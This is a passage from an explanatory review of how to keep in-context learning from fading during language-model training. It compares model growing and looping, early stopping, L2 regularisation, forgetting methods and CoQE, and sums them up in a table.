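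Kapl and colleagues ran the most extensive tests on language models. They pretrained models of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights, on 100 to 419 billion tokens. At the largest size, the grown model solved about 7 percentage points more school mathematics problems than the ordinary one when given eight worked examples in the prompt. It was worse at predicting early tokens in a text but better from about the thousandth token onwards. Growing the model also reduced training computation by an estimated 26 per cent, because the network was shallower for much of the training.

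The looped model had about 2.45 billion distinct weights. It also did better on the mathematics problems, though its advantage nearly vanished with eight examples. It was still worse at predicting text, even late in a document.

Duplication seems to spread circuits that form early. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the largest grown model descended from just two heads in the original four layers. Disabling induction heads also hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues suggest that repeating these circuits makes them harder for memorised associations to displace.

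The language-model results show better use of context, but they don't show protection against fading, because the ordinary models were not known to be losing their few-shot ability. Each comparison also used one training run per model.

### Stopping early

With early stopping, developers train the model as usual, test ICL at intervals and keep the checkpoint with the best score. In 2023, Singh and colleagues considered this the only effective way to get both ICL and recall in one model, because L2 regularisation had left so little recall. Early stopping worked best on moderately skewed data, where the model had learned some labels before ICL faded.

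The training loss can't show when to stop training, so the method depends on the choice of test. In the 2023 experiments, the flip test revealed a decline while the standard ICL score was still holding up. Singh and colleagues note that language-model developers often include few-shot tasks in the tests they use to choose training settings, which may already give some protection.

Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression, even a model stopped at the ideal moment will typically not have reached the generalising predictor. The model first learns a crude version of ridge regression. The finer terms are more complicated, so it is likely to learn them alongside details of the training tasks.

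Stopping early also means the model misses everything it would have learned later. Pythia-1.4B handled unseen tokens best near the start of pretraining, when it was still poor at most other things. A single good score is a weak reason to stop, because some abilities change sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

### Weighing the remedies

For each remedy, the table shows how well it prevents fading, how much IWL it leaves intact, and whether researchers have tried it on a language model.

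| Remedy | Effect on fading | IWL afterwards | Language-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Stops it within the runs | Little or none | Short fine-tuning, no benefit |
| Active forgetting | Stops it for unseen tokens | None | None for ICL |
| Temporary forgetting | Stops it for unseen tokens within the runs | About 90 per cent on common tokens | Fine-tuning, large benefit on one task |
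| More classes | Postpones it | Slower to develop | None |
| Label noise | Unknown | Slower to develop | None |
| CoQE | Unknown beyond short runs | High | Short fine-tuning, benefit on one task |
| Growing or looping | Leaves more ICL but does not stop it | Lower | Pretraining, better use of context |
| Early stopping | Avoids it by ending training | Depends on the data | No controlled test |

Exact copies compare well with these remedies because they slowed or prevented fading without noticeably reducing recall. Another remedy, choosing tasks whose higher-order statistics match those of a normal distribution, has worked only in regression. Changing only the value matrices protects in-context learning during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

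Temporary forgetting and CoQE kept the most recall because they have the model use memory for some inputs and context for others. With temporary forgetting, the model uses memory for common words and context for rare ones. With CoQE, it uses context for labels that appear there and memory for the rest. L2 regularisation doesn't divide the inputs this way. It penalises all the weights at once, so a penalty strong enough to keep ICL also removes most of what the model has memorised.
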